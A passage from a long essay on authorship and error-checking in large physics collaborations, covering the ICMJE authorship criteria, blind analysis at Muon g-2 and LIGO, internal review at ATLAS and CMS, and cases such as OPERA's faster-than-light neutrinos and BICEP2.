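- draft the paper or revise it critically
- approve the final version
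- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, in ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated and resolved

A physicist who calibrated photon energies for the Higgs search easily meets the first condition but probably not the second, since only a few people draft or substantially revise each paper. Whether LIGO members meet the third condition, approving the final version, depends on whether silence during the final week counts as approval.

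Habgood-Coote takes the fourth condition to mean that readers may hold every author accountable for every claim. This gives all authors a reason to check the whole paper, which is feasible for five people but not for thousands. If each of 2,900 authors spent one day checking a paper, the check would take about 13 working years in total. In a collaboration that published fifty papers a year, every member would spend fifty days of that year checking papers.

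The condition can also be read less strictly, as requiring authors to ensure that somebody investigates a question, but not to be able to investigate it themselves. Medical Journals Sweden's *Authorship policy* sets a similar standard, saying that authors should be able to take responsibility for specific portions of an article and to identify who is accountable for the rest. Many members of ATLAS could probably meet this standard for most of its papers if they had the internal notes in front of them.

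Even so, they would fail the ICMJE test as a whole, because the same person must meet all four conditions. If one group takes the data, another writes the paper and a third answers for it, the paper has no authors under this test. Barton Moffatt, whom Habgood-Coote cites, calls such a paper an orphan paper.

### Five functions, four roles

Habgood-Coote thinks no rule for choosing authors can work well, because the five functions of authorship conflict. The right-hand column of the table applies these functions to an author list like that of ATLAS.

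| Function | What authorship is for | With an alphabetical list of all qualified members |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Recognising people's part in an achievement | Covers nearly everyone who helped, but not how much each did |
| Speaker | Establishing who asserts the claims, and so has to believe them, know them to be true, keep them consistent, and defend or retract them | Works only if the speaker is the collaboration as a whole |
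| Credibility | Helping readers judge how far to believe the paper | Readers go by the collaboration's name |
| Accountability | Giving people someone to praise or blame | Everyone gets a small share |
| Market | Rewarding scientists with something that helps them get jobs and prizes | All members get the same reward, so employers need letters and other evidence |

Suppose a physicist spent ten years building part of a detector but doubts a claim that colleagues have based on its data. The physicist deserves credit for the work but has a reason to stay off the author list, because they do not believe the claim. LIGO lets this person withdraw, but they then lose the credit.

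In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony hired unemployed hairdressers and political refugees to calculate trigonometric and logarithmic tables. Their work required only addition and subtraction. These workers deserve credit for the tables, but only Prony, and perhaps the mathematicians who helped him set up the calculations, could vouch for the results.

Habgood-Coote would abolish authors and name people in four roles instead. Contributors did some of the work. Writers wrote the paper, and have to believe its claims, know that they are true and make them consistent. A spokesperson organises the replies to criticism and decides about retraction. (This would be a role on one paper, unlike the elected head of a collaboration.) A guarantor gives their word that everything in the paper is true, and takes the blame if it isn't. *What's the Point of Authors?* itself uses these roles.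 It lists 41 contributors, including Habgood-Coote, who is also the writer, spokesperson and guarantor.

Under this scheme the doubting physicist could be only a contributor. An ATLAS paper could keep its full list of contributors and also name a few people who wrote it and would answer questions. ATLAS would probably object that the writers would then get most of the recognition, which is also its objection to publishing the internal notes. Filling the role of guarantor is a more serious problem, because nobody can vouch first-hand for every step of the Higgs search. Habgood-Coote suggests leaving the role empty, making people work until someone can fill it, or giving it to a group.

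### Can anyone answer for the paper?

The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg think the problem has no solution for research that is "radically collaborative", meaning that it involves many specialists at different institutions and nobody has the overview needed to bring all their work together. Their examples are particle physics, climate modelling and medical trials at many sites.

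As Habgood-Coote presents the argument, an author must be able to vouch for a result, defend it against challenges, and revise it if necessary. Prony could do all this because he controlled the methods. In radically collaborative research nobody has that control, so no individual or group can claim to be the author. Habgood-Coote agrees that nobody can be the speaker or take responsibility for such a paper, but sees no problem with giving everyone credit.

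Collaborations do have procedures for answering questions. If a LIGO paper names a corresponding author for the collaboration, it gives only the title "LSC spokesperson" and an email address. The collaboration's council elects a spokesperson every two years, so a reader who writes ten years after publication should still reach someone whose job is to find an answer. When journal referees raise questions, the relevant working groups see the questions and the draft reply. In ALICE, the committee that prepared the paper drafts the reply, other members review it, and the spokesperson settles any dispute.

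ALICE also has rules for mistakes in preliminary figures, which it shows at conferences before the paper is out. If someone finds an error that undermines a figure's message, the conveners take it to the Physics Board, and ALICE withdraws the figure. Members must then write a note documenting the error, and the Physics Board decides whether to issue a corrected figure or wait for the final publication. Correcting a published paper is more serious, but it also requires someone to receive the complaint, find people who can investigate it, and have the authority to act on the findings.

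These procedures count against the claim that no group can answer for such a paper. A collaboration can defend and revise its results without anyone in it understanding all of them. However, the spokesperson of a physics collaboration can pass on the specialists' answers but often cannot judge them. In Wagenknecht's terms, the spokesperson depends opaquely on most of the specialists, whereas Prony's dependence on his workers was translucent. He presumably did not redo every sum, but he could have done any of them himself.

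This matters most when the fault lies between two specialties. In ALICE, the groups responsible for each part of the detector supply software and correction parameters for everyone else. Suppose a correction is right for most collisions but wrong for a rare kind that one analysis depends on. The detector group can truthfully say that its correction is sound, and the analysts that they applied it as instructed. Seeing the problem takes someone who knows enough about both the correction and the analysis, and the spokesperson cannot find that person by asking each group about its own part.

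Being accountable also means bearing the consequences. The spokesperson who receives a complaint may not have been in office when the collaboration published the paper, and the person who made the mistake may have left. Brad Wray and Line Edslev Andersen studied retractions from the journal *Science* and found that all the authors had signed most of them, whether the cause was error or fraud. Teams can evidently take responsibility together, although few are close to the size of ATLAS. Sharing the blame for one bad paper may do very little harm to a member of a very large collaboration. Damage to that person's reputation among colleagues could be more serious, and colleagues can trace who did what through the internal notes. But ALICE keeps its analysis notes within the collaboration, so an outside critic may learn that a result was wrong without learning whose work was at fault.

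## Blind analysis: fixing the method before seeing the answer

An honest, careful physicist can bias a result without noticing. Suppose the physicist measures a known quantity and gets a surprising value. They look for mistakes, fix one and try again. When the value comes out close to the expected one, they stop looking. Each correction may be sound, but any mistake that pulled the result towards the expected value is still there, because nobody had a reason to search for it.

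Blind analysis guards against choosing a method because of the answer it gives. Physicists fix the method without knowing the result, and they reveal the result, or "unblind" it, only after colleagues have approved the method. A member of the collaboration who could never check the analysis can at least find out whether the analysts knew the result when they chose the method.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

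Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common kind of experimenter's bias in their field. Frank Dunnington warned of it in 1932, after measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus that should have been 340 degrees. Dunnington asked the machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly that, and did not learn its true value until the rest of the work was finished.

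The classic suspected case is a set of four measurements of the speed of light, made between 1930 and 1940, that were about 17 km/s too low as a group. According to a later post-mortem, the investigators may have kept looking for errors until their results were close to the accepted value, and then stopped.

Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in four quantities from particle physics, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average of the earlier ones and with the value accepted in 2004. For each set of comparisons they calculated χ², the sum of the squared differences, with each difference expressed in units of its uncertainty. If the measurements had scattered as expected from their error bars, χ² would have been about 83. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the 2004 values, so physicists' results tended to be closer to what their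 predecessors had published than to the modern values.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves and say that the effect is not striking. Successive experiments often used the same techniques, so they could have shared an undiscovered error even if nobody favoured an expected answer. Since even 131 is well above 83, many of the error bars were probably too small.

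Bias can also enter through cuts, the requirements that events must meet to stay in the sample. A cut often has a wide range of reasonable settings, and the result varies by chance across that range. Suppose an analysis starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten cuts that each keep 90%, which should leave about 872. If the physicists pick settings that each keep 1% too many events where they hope to see a signal, they end up with about 963, a three-sigma excess even though the sample contains no signal. Klein and Roodman concede that a bias of 1% per cut would take some effort. The danger is greater in searches for very rare processes, where a single event can decide the outcome and almost any event looks odd if inspected closely enough.

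A collaboration has to prevent an analyst's hopes from shifting a result, because it can't estimate the size of that shift and include it in the error bar as it can with most systematic uncertainties.

### Ways to hide an answer

The simplest technique is to hide the region of the data where a signal would appear. Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory introduced it around 1990, in a search for a forbidden decay of a neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. The physicists knew what mass and momentum such a decay would have, so they drew a box around those values and did not look inside until they had tuned their cuts on events outside it. When they opened the box, it was empty, which let them set an upper limit on how often the decay happens.

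This works only if physicists know where the signal should be and can predict the background inside the box from the events around it. They can also miss something obvious. The physicist Burt Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare pion decay in which the team concentrated on reducing backgrounds, because an earlier experiment had found the decay to be rarer than one in a million. Then the team heard that a group at CERN had seen it at about one in ten thousand. Richter changed a setting and saw the decay, which had been visible since the first day.

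A second technique, the hidden offset, suits measurements of a single number. The analysis software adds a secret constant C to the true result x, so that the analysts see only

x + C

Two teams can use this to check each other. In the example below, each team starts with its own secret offset, and both later switch to a common one.

| | Team A | Team B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True result of the analysis (nobody sees this) | 5.20 | 5.24 | 0.04 |
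| Team's own secret offset | +3.70 | −1.45 | −5.15 |
| What the team sees | 8.90 | 3.79 | −5.11 |
| What it sees with a common secret offset of +2.35 | 7.55 | 7.59 | 0.04 |

At first the teams see numbers 5.11 apart, but their different hidden offsets conceal the real difference, so neither team can drift towards the other's result. Once they share an offset C, it cancels, since (x_B + C) − (x_A + C) = x_B − x_A, and they learn that their results differ by 0.04. If the results should agree to within 0.01, at least one team has probably made a mistake. They can look for it without knowing whether correcting it will bring them closer to the published value.

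An offset hides the result but not changes in it. If team A tightens a cut and its result rises by 0.03, the number on the screen also rises by 0.03. KTeV first used a hidden offset to measure a slight difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. It also multiplied the result by a secret +1 or −1 to hide the direction of any change. The physicists had to reveal the sign early because they could not fully evaluate their systematic errors without knowing it. Graphs can also reveal the answer. At the BaBar experiment in California, physicists could have read a similar asymmetry directly from a plot of decay times, so they scrambled the plot as well.

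Some experimenters hide a property of the apparatus instead. In a test of Newton's law of gravity at Irvine in the 1980s, the group knew one of its test masses only to 1%, and someone outside the group kept the exact figure. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a more recent design, in which a program adds a random offset of up to 8 kHz to the microwave frequency and the physicists leave the encrypted value with an outsider.

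Offsets are awkward when the result is a count of events, so physicists can mix in fake signals instead. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the Sun had knocked loose in a tank of heavy water. For its second measurement, the collaboration included in the data an unknown number of neutrons produced by cosmic rays, which look almost the same. It also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%, because with additions alone members would have known that the true count was no higher than the one they saw. The final flux was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, in good agreement with the 5.09 million of the first measurement.

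The last technique is to unblind a small sample, develop the whole analysis on it, and then apply the analysis unchanged to the rest. In an early search for bursts of gravitational waves, LIGO physicists tuned their methods on 10% of the data and then discarded that 10%. The sample has to be large enough to reveal the backgrounds. It also has to be typical of the rest, and it won't be if the detector behaved differently in other months. The technique protects only against tuning cuts to chance fluctuations, but it is still useful in searches for new particles, where nobody knows which mass to hide. The ATLAS two-photon team took a related precaution by settling its method before looking at the 2012 data.

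### The muon's secret clock

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab combined several of these ideas. A muon is a heavy relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists express as a number g. In the simplest theory, g is exactly 2. Short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise g slightly, and unknown particles would contribute too. Physicists measure the anomaly, a = (g − 2)/2, and compare it with the Standard Model's prediction. An experiment at Brookhaven had found a value that disagreed with the prediction, and the discrepancy grew to about 3.5 sigma as the theory improved. Everyone at Fermilab knew both the Brookhaven value and the predicted one, and could have hoped to confirm either.

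The experimenters stored muons in a magnetic ring, where the muons' spins turned relative to their direction of travel. Muons emit positrons when they decay, and the rate of high-energy positrons rises and falls about 229,000 times a second as the spins turn. The experimenters calculated the anomaly from this frequency and the strength of the magnetic field.

The experiment measured a frequency using a main clock that nominally ticked 40 million times a second. According to the *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), the clock's real setting was a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. The analysts could work out very precisely how many ticks one turn of the spin took, but they didn't know exactly how long a tick lasted. They could therefore only place the frequency within a range of about 11 Hz, though they eventually measured it to about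 0.03 Hz.

Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* explains that two Fermilab scientists from outside the collaboration set the clock in March 2018. They were Joe Lykken, the laboratory's deputy director of research, and Greg Bock, Lykken's deputy. Lykken told Gizmodo that nobody else had access to the true frequency. The readouts were in a locked cabinet, and the settings from the first run were in two sealed envelopes in Lykken's office. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) describes how outside scientists checked the clock every week. The checks were needed because unnoticed drift would have spoiled the measurement. Rick Ford joined Bock and Lykken for the final data.

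The analysis teams also hid their results from one another. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that, for the first result, each team chose a phrase, which a program turned into an offset of up to about 24 parts per million. The same phrase always gave the same offset, but the program did not display the offset. When the teams had finished their analyses, including the systematic uncertainties, they switched to a common offset and compared results. They removed that offset and learned the clock frequency only after deciding to publish.

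They did so for the first time on 25 February 2021. According to Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer*, most of the collaboration's 200 or so members joined a video call, and two leading members opened an envelope containing the frequency. The result confirmed Brookhaven's value, with an uncertainty of 460 parts per billion. A second result in 2023 reduced the uncertainty to about 200 parts per billion.

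For the third and last result, five teams produced 20 analyses of each of four datasets. *Fermilab Muon g-2 final result* (Lusiani, 2025) describes how the teams looked for inconsistencies while their offsets still differed. Each team used its own offset on every dataset, so the difference between two teams' results should have stayed about the same from one dataset to the next. If it did not, something other than the offsets was contributing to it.

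The later comparison with a common offset exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average. The teams fixed them, which changed those results by a few parts per billion. The collaboration then approved the result and unblinded it on 20 May 2025. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the anomaly from all six years of data as 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, better than the goal of 140. That is like measuring a kilometre to within about an eighth of a millimetre.

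By then theorists had changed the prediction. One of its main ingredients had come from other experiments that disagreed with one another, and theorists had replaced it with computer calculations based on the theory of quarks and gluons. The new prediction agrees with the measurement. CERN Courier's *Fermilab’s final word on muon g-2* (2025) concludes that this severely undermines the anomaly, though theorists still have tensions to resolve. Because of the clock, there is little reason to suspect the experimenters of steering their result towards either prediction, but their precautions don't guard against bias in the theorists' choices.

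### The Big Dog

Gravitational-wave physicists had a different problem, because by 2010 nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave and a false claim would have been a disaster. Analysts might therefore have been too eager to believe in a signal or too eager to dismiss it. To guard against this, LIGO and Virgo agreed on blind injections, in which a few members could secretly add simulated signals to the data. Those members would record what they had done in an envelope that stayed closed until the searches were complete. Everyone else knew that there might be one fake signal, several or none.

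On 16 September 2010, the detectors registered a strong signal of the kind expected from two merging black holes or neutron stars. Jonah, a graduate student who had helped build the alert system, was on call that night. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, he recalls that a phone woke him at 2:40 a.m. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. Telescopes on the ground and the Swift satellite searched that part of the sky for an afterglow, but early results showed none.

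The collaborations spent six months on it. According to LIGO, teams estimated that noise alone would produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years, looked for faults that could affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart, and worked out the masses and position of the source. They wrote a paper announcing evidence for the first direct detection, and a separate committee reviewed everything. The collaborations' members then voted unanimously that the work was good enough to publish.

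On 14 March 2011, about 300 members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations met in Arcadia, California, with another 100 watching by video. Jay Marx opened the envelope, which showed that the Big Dog was a fake signal.

The envelope also showed two discrepancies with the analysts' results. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major, but the injection team had simulated a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours the members traced both discrepancies to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the waves and had a sign error in one detector's signal that shifted the apparent position. When they accounted for these mistakes, the analysis recovered the right values.

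Slides from LIGO (2017) explain that the uncertainty was useful because it made people who expected a Nobel Prize consider that the signal might be fake, and people who wanted to dismiss it and get some sleep consider that it might be real. Unlike an offset, the exercise also tested the collaboration as a whole, from the night-time alert to the final vote, even though no member could have checked every step. But one success shows only that the collaboration could find a kind of signal it was looking for. It is little evidence of how often the collaboration would mistake an unfamiliar kind of noise for a wave.

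Blind injections also made people slower to believe a real signal. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave on 14 September 2015, one member immediately concluded, according to LIGO's *New Territory*, that someone had made an injection and forgotten to flag it. When a colleague denied having done so, the member suspected the blind injection team.

### What blinding misses

Blinding addresses only experimenter's bias. If both teams in the table had used a calibration that was wrong by 0.30, their results would both be wrong by 0.30 but would still differ by only 0.04, and unblinding would not reveal the error.

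Something like this happened in the muon experiment. The light sensors in the calorimeters became slightly less sensitive for a moment after each positron hit them. The positrons arrived in a rhythm set by the muons' spins, so the loss of sensitivity followed the same rhythm and biased the measured frequency by around 40 parts per billion. The effect was too small for the laser system that monitored the sensors during data-taking to detect. Separate analyses did not reveal it either, because all the teams used the same calorimeters. Their earlier fits had contained a slow leftover trend, which the effect now largely explains. While working on the last dataset, the collaboration also improved its model of a brief magnetic disturbance and found a sign error in another correction. Both published results had been through the full blinding procedure, but the three changes together moved the first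 by 50 parts per billion and the second by 98, about half of the second result's stated uncertainty.

A wrong simulation can do similar damage. In a hidden-box search, physicists use simulation to decide where to put the box and to estimate what share of real signals their cuts will keep. If the simulation is wrong, they may strictly hide a region that contains no signal, or calculate the wrong rate from an unbiased count. The Big Dog's outdated wave model shows how a mismatch between model and signal can mislead hundreds of careful people about what they are looking at. They discovered the mistake because someone had written down the right answer, which nobody can do for a real signal.

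Blinding also doesn't stop deliberate cheating. An analyst who wanted to recover a software offset could probably do so, since the program that applies it must have access to it. A clock in a locked cabinet is harder to reach, but then members depend on the people who hold the key.

### Changes after unblinding

If a collaboration finds an obvious mistake after unblinding, Klein and Roodman allow it to change the analysis. They see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind, but they recommend that the paper say which changes the physicists made after unblinding.

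Suppose physicists open the box and find events that are plainly background, which a forgotten cut would have removed. They can keep the events, count them as background and accept a weaker limit, or they can apply the forgotten cut and work out how doing so late affects the statistics. They may not adjust cuts to remove or keep particular events. Ideally they choose between the permitted options before opening the box, when they don't yet know which one will make the result look better.

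Disclosure matters because stopping bias returns once the team sees the answer. A team has a motive to look for faults only if the result is disappointing. Any fault it finds may be real, but readers need to know when the team found it to judge whether anyone would have looked for it had the result been welcome. The gravity group at Irvine therefore published both its original blind result and its later improvements to the analysis.

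The muon collaboration had already published its first two results when it corrected them, so it could not be blind to them. But it finalised all three corrections before unblinding the last dataset, so nobody could have chosen the corrections to make the old results agree with the new one.

Collaborations can also reduce the need for late changes by controlling who decides to unblind. Klein and Roodman suggest that a wider group than the analysts should approve unblinding as part of internal review. The muon collaboration required its members to agree unanimously, according to *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*. Colleagues who review an analysis before unblinding don't know the result either, so they have no reason to be more lenient when it is welcome.

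## Independent teams and internal review

Blinding cannot reveal a mistake in the method itself. To find such mistakes, members of a collaboration review one another's work, and sometimes several groups do the same work independently. How much these checks should reassure a member who can't judge the analysis depends on which mistakes the checks catch in practice and whether the checkers make the same mistakes as the analysts.

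### From proposal to journal

In both ATLAS and CMS, a paper passes from a small analysis team to a working group and a review committee, and then to everyone who will sign it. The table combines the procedure that CMS described in 2011 with the ATLAS procedure described in *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020).

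| Stage | CMS | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Conveners accept a proposal and list it in a database open to all members | The analysis team forms, and conveners and an editorial board take charge of overseeing it |
| Early review | The team gives a pre-approval talk; any member can read the analysis at least a week before | The editorial board reviews the analysis and its supporting notes, and decides whether it is worth publishing |
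| Approval of the physics | A review committee, typically of three people, questions the team; an approval talk follows, with two weeks' notice and frozen documents | An approval meeting discusses comments from the board and the collaboration |
| Comments from all members | One collaboration-wide review | Two circulations, one before the approval meeting and one after |
| Sign-off | A final reading, then the publication committee | A closure meeting, then the publication committee's chair, then the spokesperson or a delegate |

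CERN also reviews the paper before the journal's referees see it. This review usually takes about a week, or two days for urgent papers, according to CERN.

The internal stages take much longer. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* follows a search for collisions that produce three W or Z bosons at once. The team's conveners and committee had to agree before it could unblind, and it spent about four months in review. At CDF, an experiment at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, members had two weeks to comment on each draft and a last 48 hours after the final presentation. Conway's *Publishing in Large Collaborations* describes a CDF paper that had a preliminary result in late 2007 but did not reach a journal until June 2009, partly because Conway was slow to start writing.

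Conferences can shorten the time available for review. For a conference that opened on 4 August 2016, CMS review committees had to clear results by 15 July, and final approvals were due only a week later, according to Fermilab's *The ICHEP race condition*. The ATLAS collaboration, by contrast, called its own process long and sometimes painful, and said it was looking for steps to drop (ATLAS, 2020).

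### Who reads the drafts, and what they find

Every CMS member gets a message inviting comments on each paper, and hundreds may respond. Junk and Lyons (2020) explain in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that most members skip most papers, so the LHC collaborations give each institute a quota to read. CERN's CMS team gets a paper to review every four to six weeks. Under CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*, two volunteers collect comments, present the draft to the group and write up the review. The group tries to focus on substance, because authors already receive many overlapping and even conflicting suggestions about wording.

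Internal review catches faults. Conway's reviewers asked questions that took weeks to answer, and the process exposed a software bug. The team repeated the last part of the analysis and found that the bug had hardly mattered. In an early ATLAS analysis, close study of the data showed that the simulation included too little of the detector's inactive material. This would have had little effect on most analyses, but it significantly affected this one. ATLAS e-News reports that a tracking expert on the review committee then joined the analysis. The team needed that expertise, but the expert was no longer an outside reader.

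In the three-boson search, colleagues who were not experts in the subject misread the result. From their comments, the team learned that its paper allowed an interpretation nobody had considered. People who lack the expertise to check an analysis can therefore still improve the paper, although the fault in this case was in the explanation, where outsiders are well placed to notice problems.

Participants chose to tell these stories, and nobody has published how often such reviews miss errors. CMS says its scrutiny is thorough enough that journals reject none of its papers. Acceptance by a journal is a weak test, since referees cannot inspect the detector or rerun the whole analysis. Even so, Junk and Lyons say that referees, who often belong to rival collaborations, sometimes find problems that thousands of authors missed. They warn of "group-think" in collaborations that have repeated the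 same arguments to themselves too often.

### Doing the work twice

Repeating an analysis can expose mistakes that reading about it would not. In the simplest form, which is common, a departing student's successor starts by reproducing the old result with the same data and software. This can reveal a mistake in the computation but not a wrong assumption, since the successor's analysis makes the same assumption.

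Separate teams within one experiment can choose different methods, as the muon teams at Fermilab did. According to Fermilab, CMS ran a second analysis for its measurement of the W boson's mass to test the theoretical assumptions of the first. But collaborations don't always keep teams apart. When the physicists on the three-boson search learned that a group at Northwestern University was interested in the same physics, the two groups merged. This gave them more people and ideas, but they lost a possible check on each other's work.

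Separate teams also share many inputs, such as the photon energy scale, so they share any mistakes in those inputs. Junk and Lyons still consider dedicated calibration groups a safeguard, because these groups keep an analysis team from unconsciously adjusting the calibration to suit its result.

LIGO searches the same data for signals with several pipelines, which are separate chains of software. Two of them, PyCBC and GstLAL, compare the data with a large bank of predicted waveforms but assess the noise differently. A third, coherent WaveBurst, looks for bursts of power that appear consistently in more than one detector, and assumes little about their shape. It flagged LIGO's first gravitational wave within three minutes. The two waveform searches later found it too, and PyCBC's estimated rate of false alarms as strong as this signal was less than one in 203,000 years. An error in the predicted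 waveforms could affect both waveform searches but not the third, while a fault in the calibrated data could affect all three.

### Two detectors and a secret

ATLAS and CMS have separate instruments, data and staff. Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle* explains that physicists designed the two experiments partly so that each could verify the other's conclusions. The detectors deliberately use different technologies. ATLAS measures photons in liquid argon and CMS in crystals, so a weakness in one technology need not affect the other experiment. Junk and Lyons consider building different detectors a better investment than duplicating one exactly.

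In June 2012 ATLAS and CMS kept their Higgs results from each other. According to Symmetry, the only people who knew both results were the spokespersons, Joe Incandela of CMS and Fabiola Gianotti of ATLAS, and a handful of CERN's senior managers. Incandela told CMS members to work independently and not worry about what ATLAS was seeing. When Gianotti showed ATLAS its result, she joked that members should not show happy faces to CMS.

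The separation was incomplete. Members of the two collaborations met too often to keep their results secret in the last few days. More importantly, both collaborations had presented early hints in December 2011 and an update in March, so each knew roughly where the other had seen a bump. In response to the December results, CMS hid the interesting region of its new data until it had settled its methods. The final masses, 126.0 GeV from ATLAS and 125.3 GeV from CMS, agreed within uncertainties of about 0.6 GeV each.

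Competition also helps keep the collaborations independent. They have separate statistics committees, partly because members fear that a rival would recommend more cautious uncertainties to make their result look less reliable. But both experiments study collisions from the same accelerator, compare them with the same theoretical predictions and simulate their detectors with versions of the same program, Geant. An error in any of these could affect both experiments.

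### How much four results are worth

A formula shows how much such shared errors cost. Suppose n results each have an error with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they are identical. The variance of the sum of the results is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. To get the variance of the average, divide by n²:

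variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Now take four results:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | σ²/4 = 0.25σ² | σ²(1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625σ² |
| Standard deviation of the average | 0.50σ | 0.79σ |
| Equivalent number of independent results | 4 | 1.6 |

Averaging four independent results halves the uncertainty, but if the results have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it by only about a fifth. Adding more equally correlated results helps little, because the variance never falls below ρσ², which here is half the variance of a single result. If a physicist wrongly treated the four results as independent and reported a five-sigma effect, the real significance would be about 3.2 sigma.

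Shared errors also make results agree better than they should. If two results each have variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. Close agreement may therefore mean that both results are right, or that both contain the same mistake. The same holds for AI reviewers, such as the seven agents that imitate a collaboration's internal review in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), if they are all built on one model.

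### Neutrinos that arrived early

On 23 September 2011, the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. CERN had sent the particles about 730 km through the Earth to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty was 7.4, which made the result a six-sigma effect. The team had kept the analysis blind by using outdated timing corrections until it settled its method.

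About 15 OPERA members declined to sign the first paper because they regarded the result as preliminary and wanted more checks before publication. Junk and Lyons write that readers should take it as a strong warning when a significant share of a collaboration refuses to sign. The dissenters were right to want more checks, but they had not identified the fault.

Physicists outside the OPERA collaboration also had reason to doubt the result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light-years away reached Earth a few hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This did not rule out OPERA's result, because the neutrinos from the star had much lower energies.

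Some suspected that OPERA had misjudged when the neutrinos left, because CERN sent the protons that made them in long pulses. The experimenters repeated the measurement with pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long. Twenty neutrinos arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average, with an uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds. The new run removed the doubt about the pulses, but it used the same clock system.

The fault in that system was a loose connector on the fibre-optic cable that carried a time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the underground laboratory. The signal reached OPERA's clock about 73 nanoseconds late, so the clock ran behind and the neutrinos seemed early. An oscillator that ticked slightly too fast had shifted the result by about 15 nanoseconds in the other direction. OPERA's own members found both problems and disclosed them in February 2012.

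Another detector in the laboratory, LVD, helped to date the fault. Some cosmic-ray muons passed through both detectors, and their recorded times showed that OPERA's clock had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds between 2008 and the end of 2011. In March, a third experiment there, ICARUS, reported that seven neutrinos had arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0 nanoseconds. OPERA's own check located the fault and ICARUS provided the independent measurement, but both came after the announcement. OPERA's spokesperson and physics coordinator resigned in March.

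### Dust in the way

BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, measured the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Many cosmologists think that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first instant, a process called inflation. Gravitational waves from inflation would have left a swirling pattern in the radiation's polarisation. On 17 March 2014, the BICEP2 collaboration announced that it had found this pattern. It reported r = 0.20, where r is the ratio of the strength of the gravitational waves to that of the density ripples from the same period, and excluded r = 0 at seven sigma.

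Dust in the Milky Way can produce the same pattern. Dust shines more brightly at higher frequencies, so astronomers can distinguish it by observing at several frequencies. BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz. The Keck Array, its successor at the same site, also detected the signal at that frequency. This was good evidence that the pattern was really in the sky, but it didn't show whether dust had caused it. In the published paper, a comparison with older data at 100 GHz disfavoured dust by only 1.7 sigma.

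The BICEP team knew about dust and estimated its contribution from several models. One model used a map from the Planck satellite that the team had taken from a conference slide, because Planck had not released the data. Brian Keating, who helped originate the programme, later wrote that members had worried about dust and had tried and failed to get Planck's data. Unlike the OPERA collaboration, the team did not split publicly.

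Within two months, physicists outside the collaboration, notably Raphael Flauger, argued that the slide did not support such a low estimate of dust. In September, Planck's measurements at higher frequencies suggested that dust could account for a signal of about the size BICEP2 had seen. The two collaborations then analysed their data together. BICEP2's measurement of the pattern held up, but the teams reported in January 2015 that r was below 0.12 at 95% confidence, with no significant evidence of waves from inflation.

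### The mass of the W boson

The W boson carries the weak force, which is responsible for some radioactive decay. Its mass is hard to measure because it often decays to a muon or electron and a neutrino, which escapes the detector. At proton colliders, physicists compare measurements such as the muon's momentum with simulations for many possible masses. These simulations depend on theoretical models of how quarks and gluons share the proton's momentum.

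In April 2022, CDF published a W boson mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, based on four million W decays, according to CERN Courier's *W mass snaps back*. The Standard Model predicts about 80,357 ± 6 MeV, so the two differed by nearly seven sigma. CDF had used an offset to hide the result from its analysts and analyzed decays to electrons and muons separately. Any objections its members raised before publication do not seem to have become public.

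The conflict prompted ATLAS to reanalyse old data with newer models of the proton, and its result stayed close to the prediction. A CMS team had already been working on its measurement for several years when CDF published, according to CERN's *CMS Achieves LHC's Most Precise W boson Mass Measurement Yet*. CMS announced its result in September 2024 and published it in April 2026 as *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (Chekhovsky, Hayrapetyan and colleagues, 2026). The paper has 2,378 authors, but IFLScience's *Physicists express huge relief as W boson mass matches expectations* puts the core group at 30 people from 10 institutions.

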